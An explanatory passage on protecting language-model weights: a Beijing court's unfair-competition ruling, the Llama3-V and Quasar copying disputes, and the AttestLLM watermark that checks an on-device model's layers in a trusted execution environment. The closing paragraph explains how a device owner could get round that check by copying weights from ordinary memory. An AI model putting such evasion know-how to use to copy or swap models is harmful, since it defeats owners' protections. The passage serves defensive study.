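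The court based its decision on unfair competition and held that copyright law did not protect the model, as National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) explains. The ruling helps an owner whose competitor uses the stolen weights in a product. It would help less against Bob, who doesn't compete with Alice, or against a surrogate that contains none of the victim's parameters.

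Publicity can get a copied model withdrawn faster. Nasery and colleagues mention Llama3-V, a 2024 model derived without proper credit from another public model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. The makers of Llama3-V withdrew it after outsiders compared the two models' behaviour.

Some disputes need no forensic test because they are about credit and nobody contests where the weights came from. In September 2026 the Spanish company Multiverse Computing promoted Quasar 1.1 438B as the highest-scoring European model. The company disclosed in its technical documents that it had built Quasar from Zhipu's public GLM-5.2, but didn't mention this in its social media posts, according to 紫牛新闻's *欧洲最强”大模型遭群嘲* (2026). Users added a note about the model's Chinese origin to one of the posts.

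### A watermark that protects the device

Watermarks can also keep unapproved models off a device. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that sells devices with a built-in language model. A reseller could replace that model with another, which might behave badly and damage the company's reputation.

The company adds a watermark to each layer of its model. To read the watermark, software feeds the layer secret inputs and uses a secret matrix to turn the outputs into a string of bits, about 20 per layer on average. The model runs in the device's ordinary memory. After every 100 tokens, software in a trusted execution environment copies a few randomly chosen layers into protected memory and checks their bits. If any bit is wrong, the software blocks the model and resets the device.

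If an attacker has changed t of the model's M layers and each check covers k of them, his chance of passing r checks is

P = [C(M − t, k) / C(M, k)]ʳ

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers. An attacker who has changed four of them has a 61 per cent chance of passing one check of four layers, and about a 0.7 per cent chance of passing all ten checks made over 1,000 tokens. If the attacker has replaced every layer, the first check should detect it. The checks made answers 8 to 9 per cent slower on average, while running the whole model in protected memory, a piece at a time, made them several times slower.

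The check has to require a perfect match, because models without the watermark still matched 55 to 81 per cent of the bits, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of a marked Llama 3, 84.84 per cent of the bits still matched but no layer passed. This is the right result for a device maker, because an altered model should not run, but an owner looking for stolen copies needs a test that a fine-tuned copy would still pass.

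AttestLLM also assumes that the device's operating system is trustworthy, which may not be true if someone like Bob owns the device. He may not need to interfere with the check, because the weights are in ordinary memory. If he can read them there, he can copy them to a computer without the check, and the model will run normally.
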